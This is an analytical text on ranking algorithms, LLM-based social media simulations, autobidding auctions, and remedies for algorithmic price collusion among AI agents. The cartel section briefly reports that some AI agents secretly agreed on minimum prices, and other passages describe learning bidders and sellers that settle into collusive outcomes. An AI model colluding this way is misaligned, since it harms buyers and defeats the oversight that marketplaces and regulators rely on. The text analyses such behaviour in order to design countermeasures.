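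The differences below are in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings typically vary. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24), and readers felt worse about those opponents afterwards (0.17). The political tweets it chose were also much angrier (0.75).

Users wanted the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the newest ones overall (0.06), but they wanted its political tweets less (0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Time spent and users' stated preferences therefore conflict for political tweets and only narrowly agree for tweets overall.

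One remedy is to rank content by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly 20 tweets they had for each user, keeping the ten that the user most wanted to see. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side than Twitter's feed did, and about as much towards opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile ones, the feed became much less hostile without showing users more of their own side.

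These results come from a single moment, so they don't capture how writers adapt to the algorithm. The newest-first feed may already contain angrier tweets because the algorithm had rewarded them, and people may follow accounts that the algorithm first showed them. Both would make the measured differences understate the algorithm's influence. However, a 2023 experiment on Facebook and Instagram that Milli and colleagues cite found no significant effect of ranking on users' hostility towards opponents over periods of up to three months. It couldn't detect changes in what people write either.

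### Whose judgement should decide

A user might click on an insult aimed at the other party, say in a survey that they don't want to see such posts, and say a month later that they were glad to know how angry people were. The click records what caught their attention, perhaps for a second. The survey answer took more thought but didn't require them to give anything up, and it may describe the reader they would like to be. Their later view draws on experience, but a month of the feed may have influenced it.

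If the effects fall mainly on the user, the user's later view should count most, provided they have an alternative to compare. A platform could give people each of two feeds for a month, in random order, and then let them choose which to keep. They would be choosing from experience of both feeds, and they would have to use the one they chose.

Some computer scientists hope to learn users' considered preferences from whether they return to the platform, a method Milli and colleagues also describe. This could work for an app that people use alone, but it fails in a product market trap, because a student who fears missing out returns as reliably as one who enjoys the posts. The choice between two feeds has a similar limit, because it can show which feed a student prefers while everyone else is on the platform, but not whether they would rather nobody used the platform.

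When a feed affects other people, the user's judgement alone can't determine whether its ranking is desirable. Many of Milli and colleagues' participants were content to keep tweets that attacked their opponents, and the opponents might reasonably object. Non-users who would pay $65 for people on their campus to stop using TikTok have no clicks to count. Better measurement of users' wishes can correct a platform that misunderstands its users, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give other people's interests.

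### Simulated users on a simple platform

If ranking causes the harm, a platform without it should be healthier. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simple platform with 500 users, all run by the language model GPT-4o-mini and each given a persona based on a respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, users could post about news items, repost other users' posts and follow one another.

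Three familiar patterns appeared. About 92% of the links were between members of the same group (an average index of −0.84). The most-followed tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. More partisan users had slightly more followers, but the correlation was 0.11, so partisanship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such harms can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation. They suggest that the harms arise because people repost what provokes them, and users discover new accounts through these reposts, follow those accounts and then see more of the same.

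But their basic platform did rank posts in a simple way. It showed each user ten posts at a time, five from accounts they followed and five from other accounts, and favoured heavily reposted posts when choosing the second five. A version in which those five were the newest posts is a fairer test of their conclusion.

In that version, the most popular user had 56 followers on average instead of 203. Inequality in follower counts, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. Users still followed their own side as much as before, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger. So in this simulation, ranking by reposts explains much of the concentration of attention but not the political separation.

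Five other changes gave mixed results:

- Favouring posts with few reposts reduced inequality, though by less than showing the newest posts did.
- Showing users more posts from the other side had little effect, because they kept engaging with their own.
- Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning raised the share of links between groups from about 8% to 13%, and greatly weakened the link between partisanship and popularity. But it concentrated attention on fewer posts.
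- Hiding follower and repost counts, or hiding users' biographies, left all three patterns mostly unchanged.

A different ranking slightly reduced political separation on this platform, even though ranking may not have caused it. When judging a ranking, a platform's owner therefore can't dismiss a remedy just because the problem has another cause.

### How far to trust the simulated users

The political separation came from the simulated users' own choices, so its credibility depends on how realistic those users are. Larooij and Törnberg found similar patterns with two other language models, so the result is not specific to GPT-4o-mini. A model told to play a Republican or a Democrat might still be more partisan than most real ones. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) argues that the way researchers construct personas drives polarisation in such simulations.

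*EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeats a similar simulation by Wang and colleagues, in which agents exchanged opinions and formed echo chambers. It reports that the result held under the original assumptions, but that the echo chambers weakened when the researchers replaced the direct exchange of opinions with a Twitter-like platform and gave the agents a simpler design. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes routinely checking whether results depend on such choices. In its own test, 100 agents with fixed opinions discuss AI regulation while the researchers vary details such as the size of the feed and the length of the agents' memory. A pattern that appears or disappears depending on these settings is weak evidence about real platforms.

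Simulated users can also be very sensitive to ranking. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) gave 13,835 simulated users feeds of 40 real tweets. When two news posts were added at random positions, each user reacted to news an average of 0.23 times per round. Putting the same two posts first and third raised this about sevenfold, to 1.62. Doubling the number of added posts without moving them to the top raised it only to 0.36.

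Li and colleagues found that adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a study of real people. They made no such comparison for moving posts to the top, and a language model that reads all 40 tweets at once may favour the first few for reasons specific to such models. Still, the result is compatible with Larooij and Törnberg's, because the order of posts can strongly affect what users react to today without determining whom they choose to follow.

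A simulation is also weak grounds for absolving real ranking algorithms, because language models learned how people behave online partly from posts written for ranked feeds. If years of engagement ranking made those writers more partisan, simulated users may be more partisan too, even on a platform without ranking. Training models only on text from before ranked feeds became common would help test this, though such models would know little about current politics.

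## Bidding programs and the choice of auction rules

Writers adapt to the rules a platform uses to rank posts. Advertisers also adapt to the rules it sets for how their programs bid for the space beside those posts. Mechanism designers judge a stable pattern by comparing the present rules with alternatives. They choose an objective, such as the total value that bidders get from the items, and work out where self-interested agents will settle under the present rules. If other feasible rules would lead the same agents to an equilibrium that scores higher on that objective, the present pattern is worse than it needs to be.

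Two ratios describe how well a set of rules performs:

price of anarchy = best possible total / total in the worst equilibrium

price of stability = best possible total / total in the best equilibrium

In the earlier game, a pair of agents gets 4 points under convention A and 2 under convention B. If we count only the agents' points and only these two conventions, the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1. The best outcome is therefore an equilibrium under the current rules, and the difficulty is getting the agents to it. When the price of stability is high, even the best equilibrium falls far short of the best possible outcome, so only new rules can help.

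### Two programs and two items

Many advertisers no longer choose individual bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) describes products in which the advertiser enters a goal and some limits, and a program does the bidding. A typical program wins as many sales as it can while keeping the average cost per sale below a target. Such a program is a value maximiser, which means it tries to win as much value as possible without spending more than that value, and money saved doesn't count towards its objective.

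Suppose two value-maximising programs bid for items A and B in separate second-price auctions, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Program 1 values A at 1 and B at 0.1. Program 2 values A at 0 and B at 1, so program 1 always gets A for nothing. The auction for B can settle in two ways.

| | Each wins its better item | Program 1 wins both |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1's bid on B | 0.1 | 2 |
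| Program 2's bid on B | 2 | 1 |
| Program 1 wins, and pays | 1, for 0 | 1.1, for 1 |
| Program 2 wins, and pays | 1, for 0.1 | nothing |
| Total value | 2 | 1.1 |
| Auctioneer's revenue | 0.1 | 1 |

Both outcomes are equilibria. In the left column, program 1 would have to pay 2 to take B, but the two items together are worth only 1.1 to it. Program 2 already has the only item it values. In the right column, program 1 has everything, and program 2 would have to pay 2 for an item worth 1 to it. The price of anarchy in this auction is 2/1.1, or about 1.8, and the price of stability is 1.

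The auctioneer earns ten times as much from the wasteful outcome. If these values are what the items would add to the advertisers' profit before advertising costs, program 1's owner keeps 0.1 instead of 1, and program 2's owner keeps nothing instead of 0.9. The outcome is still an improvement by program 1's goal, which is value won, not profit.

The outcome depends on what a program does when it has money to spare. In *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) use a definition of equilibrium in which each program multiplies all its values by one number to get its bids. It raises that number until it hits its spending limit or a fixed cap. Program 1 pays nothing for A, so it keeps raising its bids. If the cap is 20, its bid on B reaches 2, program 2 can't afford to win, and the wasteful outcome is the only equilibrium.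 If the cap is 9, program 1's bid on B stops at 0.9, so program 2 wins B at that price and the total value is 2.

### Programs that learn to bid

These value maximisers have a fixed goal and know what the items are worth. Other bidding programs learn by trial and error, and the choice of auction can greatly affect how they bid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs compete for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and had no memory of earlier bids. In theory, both should bid 0.95 whether the winner pays its own bid (a first-price auction) or the second-highest bid.

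Over 1,000 runs of a million auctions each, average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction. The researchers traced the difference to what a winner learns. In a first-price auction, a program that wins by a wide margin can earn more by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, a winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it gains nothing by lowering that bid.

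The low bids fluctuate. Suppose both programs bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. If one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. The other starts losing, tries other bids, and may also arrive at 0.35. Each then earns 0.325 on average, slightly less than its table entry for bidding 0.30, so both tend to drift back down.

Banchio and Skrzypacz found that telling bidding programs the winning bid stops them from settling on bids below the competitive level. A program that bids 0.35 and is told that its rival did too can calculate that a bid of 0.30 would have earned nothing. It then lowers its estimate of what bidding 0.30 earns, and bids rise to about the competitive level. When Google moved its advertising exchange to first-price auctions in 2019, it began telling buyers the lowest bid that would have won. The experiment suggests a good reason for this disclosure,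 but Google's choice is not evidence that the disclosure worked.

Neither auction wastes any value. The item is worth 1 to both programs, so the total value is 1 whoever wins and whatever they pay, and the price of anarchy is 1. The low bids only move 0.71 per auction from the auctioneer to the bidders. An assessor will therefore find nothing wrong with the bids when counting total value, but a serious failure when counting the auctioneer's revenue.

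The simulation makes the size of the effect look more certain than it is. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the low bids depend on the programs' settings, including the starting values in their tables. Banchio and Skrzypacz had set these values far too high, the same method that produced high prices without any threat in some pricing experiments.

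*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023) varied many settings at once and found that the auction format made almost no difference to Q-learning programs with constant values. These programs' Q-tables started at or near zero, which may explain the conflict with other results. With more sophisticated learning programs, first-price auctions brought in less revenue, but with programs that spread a fixed budget over many auctions, they brought in more. The number of bidders usually mattered more than the format.

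Rawat also warns that a program bidding low to save its budget can look as if it is colluding. An auctioneer who responded by switching to second-price auctions would lose revenue. The auctioneer could tell the two apart by giving a few programs larger budgets. If tight budgets cause the low bids, those programs should start to bid more.

Results from other auctions are mixed. Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game*, modelled public contracts that go to the lowest bidder. A high price paid off only if every firm asked for it, and learning programs mostly failed to coordinate. When they did coordinate, the pattern reinforced itself. In simulated electricity markets, *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) found that learning bidders could keep prices above the competitive level, particularly when the network had reached its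 limits. Full power lines can protect local generators from distant competitors, so adding line capacity might help buyers more than changing the auction format.

### How much value can automated bidding lose?

Computer scientists have worked out how bad the equilibria of various auctions can get, mostly by measuring liquid welfare, which counts what an advertiser wins only up to its budget. If one advertiser values a set of slots at 100 and has a budget of 10, while another values them at 20 and has a budget of 20, liquid welfare is higher when the second advertiser wins them. Aggarwal and colleagues explain liquid welfare as the most revenue that a fully informed seller could collect. It therefore measures ability to pay, and it leaves out the people who see the advertisements.

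Several recent bounds cover programs that never settle on fixed bids. They apply to any pattern of bidding in which no bidder could do better by switching to one fixed way of bidding. Programs with low best-in-hindsight regret approach such patterns. Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, proved bounds of this kind for first-price auctions with value maximisers, profit maximisers and mixtures of the two. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, proved them for profit maximisers with budgets in many auction formats.

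Two other results concern equilibria only. *Autobidding Equilibria in Sponsored Shopping* (2026) covers auctions for ranked slots, where each advertiser pays according to the next bid down. Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian (2026), in *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies*, study profit-maximising bidders without budgets, who must each set their bids by multiplying all their values by a single number.

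| Auction | Bidders | Price of anarchy | Share of the best total that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Value maximisers | 2 | 50% |
| First-price | Value maximisers | 2 | 50% |
| First-price | Value and profit maximisers | 2.19 | 46% |
| First-price | Profit maximisers with budgets | 2.19 | 46% |
| Second-price | Profit maximisers with budgets | 2 | 50% |
| Ranked slots, next bid down | Profit maximisers with budgets | 2.58 | 39% |
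| Ranked slots, next bid down | Value maximisers | 2 | 50% |
| First-price, one multiplier | Profit maximisers without budgets | 1.58 | 63% |

Each figure describes the worst possible auction, and a typical auction may lose much less. The table is therefore a poor guide to which format is better in practice. Some figures also depend on assumptions that real bidding programs may not meet. For profit maximisers in second-price and ranked-slot auctions, Kroll and colleagues assume that nobody overbids. Without that assumption, a bidder who values an item at 0.01 could bid 1 while a rival who values it at 1 bids nothing. Neither would gain by changing its bid, and the auction would lose 99% of the value.

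Even so, the bounds show that stability guarantees little. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the world spent more than $1 trillion on advertising in 2024, so a guarantee of keeping half the value isn't very reassuring.

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that an auctioneer can't always improve the outcome by steering the programs towards a better equilibrium without changing the rules. In their auctions the price of stability is also 1.58, so in some cases even the best equilibrium loses 37% of the value. An equilibrium may not exist, even with two bidders and two items.

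Anagnostides and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions with value maximisers, finding an equilibrium even slightly better than the worst one is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every large case. Small cases like the two-item auction are easy, and many real auctions may be too, but an auctioneer can't assume theirs will be.

Changing the rules can be more effective. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues examine minimum prices in first-price auctions. The price of anarchy depends on η, which measures how close the minimum prices are to the most that each item could bring in, from 0 (no use) to almost 1 (nearly exact). It is 2 − η for value maximisers and e/(e − 1 + η) for profit maximisers. At η = 0.9, these are 1.10 and 1.04.

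The same remedy works in the two-item auction. Suppose the auctioneer sets a minimum price of 0.95 on each item, and programs always bid at least their values. Program 1 would have to pay at least 1.95 for both items, more than they are worth to its advertiser, so each program wins its better item. Total value returns to 2 and revenue rises to at least 1.90. The advertisers still keep at most 0.10 between them, as in the wasteful outcome, so all the recovered value goes to the auctioneer. If the auctioneer overestimates A's value and sets its minimum price at 1.05, nobody buys A.

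The auctioneer can also favour the bidders who value an item most. *Towards Efficient Auctions in an Auto-bidding World* (Deng and Mao, 2021) studies boosts that the auctioneer adds to bids before choosing the winner. Suppose the auctioneer adds each program's value for B to that program's bid, and the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. If program 2 bids 1, program 1 has to pay 1.90 for B and can't afford it. Like minimum prices, boosts require good estimates of what the items are worth.

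### Steering buyers to sellers who cut prices

A marketplace such as Amazon chooses which sellers buyers see, though it doesn't set the sellers' prices. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2020) studies a rule under which the marketplace shows only the sellers with the lowest prices. Sellers then compete to appear at all, and if they compete fully, the price falls to cost. Buyers pay less but have fewer products to choose from.

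Their model uses the same demand formula as the four-seller coffee market, so we can work out what the rule would do there.

| Sellers shown | Price if sellers compete | Consumer surplus | Price if sellers fully collude | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.331 | 1.019 | 2.054 | 0.360 |
| Three | 1.000 | 1.276 | 2.000 | 0.347 |
| Two | 1.000 | 1.176 | 1.925 | 0.327 |
| One | 1.000 | 1.005 | 1.802 | 0.291 |

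Buyers gain a lot when the marketplace hides one or two sellers if the sellers compete, but they lose from every version of the rule if the sellers keep colluding, because the price falls too little to make up for the missing brands. The rule makes collusion harder to sustain. With one seller shown, collusion lasts only if each seller values next round's profit at 75% or more of today's, compared with 56% when buyers see all four. Firms that change prices every hour will still meet that condition easily.

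Johnson and colleagues therefore designed a second rule that rewards a price cut for longer. A seller that cuts its price keeps its extra visibility in later rounds, as long as it doesn't raise the price again and no rival undercuts it by more than a small margin. Rivals can't win those customers back by matching the cut, so they can't easily punish it. In theory, the rule breaks up full collusion even among sellers who are almost infinitely patient.

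In simulations with Q-learning sellers, showing buyers only the cheapest sellers lowered prices, but buyers sometimes lost overall, especially when the programs gave future profit a lot of weight. When buyers gained, their surplus sometimes rose by more than 35%. Under the longer-lasting reward, the gain sometimes exceeded 75%. The simulated programs were simple, and the operator of a real marketplace would also have to consider whether sellers can cover their fixed costs when the price is close to the cost of supplying a unit.

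### Promises that nobody has to keep

Agents that could all do better may need only outside intervention to get there. Madmon and Tennenholtz call whoever intervenes a mediator. A mediator can forbid options (as in their bargaining example), offer payments, recommend actions, or control what agents know, for instance by telling losing bidders the winning bid.

In one of their examples, two firms choose a format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose free-form language, firm 1 gets 5 and firm 2 gets 3. If both choose a structured format, firm 1 gets 3 and firm 2 gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. In the equilibrium where both firms choose at random, they often mismatch, and their combined payoff averages only 1.83, compared with 8 when they choose the same format.

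A mediator can fix this by promising firm 1 a bonus of 6 if it chooses language and firm 2 doesn't. Language is then firm 1's best choice whatever firm 2 does, so firm 2 chooses it too, and the mediator never has to pay. If the bonus is below 5, firm 1 may still prefer to match firm 2. If it is above 12, the firms could earn more by mismatching on purpose and sharing the bonus.

This solution favours firm 1. A mediator could treat the firms equally by tossing a coin to choose a format and recommending it to both. Neither firm gains by ignoring the recommendation, and each gets 4 on average.

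Promises could also move a population between conventions A and B. If a mediator offers 1.5 to any agent that plays A against a B-player, even the first agent to switch to A gains by it. Once everyone has switched, the mediator pays nothing more. But if every play of A lowers a bystander's payoff by 5, the same promise moves the population into a harmful convention. The bystander could reverse the move by offering 2.5 to any agent that plays B against an A-player.

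Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that payments need someone who can make and enforce them. A platform that charges agents for each request can adjust its fees. Networks of open-source agents often have nobody in that position.

### Borrowing from the fight against cartels

Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the methods governments have long used against human collusion into sanctions, leniency for those who confess, monitoring, market design and governance, and suggest a version of each for AI agents. A platform could lower a colluding agent's reward, cut off its communication channels, or exclude it from the market for a time. In one simulation, fines worked fairly well against collusion among language-model sellers.

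Idowu and colleagues also report an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024), who penalised Q-learning programs whenever they charged more than the market average. As the penalty grew, collusion fell almost to zero. This result may be hard to repeat outside a simulation, because the penalty changed how the programs learned, and a firm that profits from high prices has no reason to install it. The penalty also wouldn't affect four sellers that had all settled on a price of 2.054, since each would be charging exactly the average. A seller with higher costs or a better product could be penalised without colluding.

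Under a leniency policy, the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. For AI agents, the platform could let the first agent to hand over its records keep its earnings. This might work when agents have secretly agreed on minimum prices, as some of Anthropic's agents did. It wouldn't help with programs that only react to one another's posted prices, because they have no secret agreement to reveal.

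Deciding whom to punish is also difficult. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can copy or slightly alter an agent with almost no effort, so an agent with a bad record can return as a new one. Fining the firm that owns the agent avoids this problem, and nobody has to work out which part of the software caused the collusion. Idowu and colleagues worry that such fines could be unfair to firms that never intended to collude. But a firm receives the extra profit whether or not it intended to collude, so recovering that profit seems fair even if a further penalty doesn't.

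The older advice to limit what competitors can learn about one another may not suit software. Authorities often follow it because a cartel needs to detect cheating. In a container shipping case, for example, the European Commission made companies stop announcing price rises that they weren't committed to. But Banchio and Skrzypacz's bidding programs competed harder when they learned the winning bid. These programs had no memory, so they couldn't have used the information to punish anyone. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that programs that remember recent bids might use the information to take turns winning, and disclosure would then reduce competition.

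### When the designer gains from the harm

All of these remedies depend on a designer who wants the better outcome, but the firm that sets the rules often has a financial interest in the result. Aggarwal and colleagues note that the advertising platform may own the bidding programs as well as run the auction. Such a platform could set the cap on bids in the two-item auction. If it cared only about revenue, it would choose a cap of 20 over a cap of 9, because its revenue would rise from 0.9 to at least 1, even though the total value would fall from 2 to 1.1.

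How a marketplace charges its sellers also affects whether it gains from ending collusion. Suppose the four coffee sellers collude at a price of 2.054, and a new rule that shows buyers only three of them would lower the price to 1. If the marketplace's fees don't affect prices, the value of sales would fall from 1.57 to 0.99 a round, while the number of sales would rise by 30%. A marketplace that takes a percentage of sales would lose more than a third of its income and so has reason to leave the collusion alone, whereas one that charges a fixed fee per sale would gain from ending it. Johnson and colleagues likewise find that whether a platform profits from helping buyers depends on how it earns its revenue. A regulator might therefore achieve more by changing the fee than by ordering the marketplace to promote competition.

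The platform's interests don't always conflict with its advertisers'. Aggarwal and colleagues show that when every advertiser spends up to its limit, revenue and liquid welfare are equal, so a platform that raises one raises the other. In the two-item auction they differ because program 1 gets A for free. This agreement covers only the platform and its advertisers. If an advertisement for a useless supplement wins a slot because it sells well, the sale adds to both revenue and liquid welfare. Neither measure includes the buyer's loss, so someone has to decide whether to include it.

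### When the agents change

An auction rule that works with today's bidding programs may fail with later ones. Rawat found that the more profitable format switches from second-price to first-price when budget-spreading programs replace learning ones. Advertisers can switch programs without telling the auctioneer, so a format chosen from experiments with one kind of program could lose money within months.

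Agents may also adapt to a rule in ways that defeat its purpose. If the auctioneer bases next month's minimum prices on this month's bids, a program that considers the future may bid less now to keep those minimums low. If a marketplace rewards the first seller to cut its price, a seller could post a high price for a day so that it has something to cut. The simulated sellers might have discovered such tricks if the experiments had made them possible, but programs only learn to exploit what the simulation contains.

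A designer can test for this by trying a new rule in some randomly chosen markets and leaving the others alone. The trial must run long enough for the programs to relearn and for firms to replace them. The designer should also record who gains at each stage, because an early fall in prices may disappear once sellers adapt, while the fees that paid for it remain.
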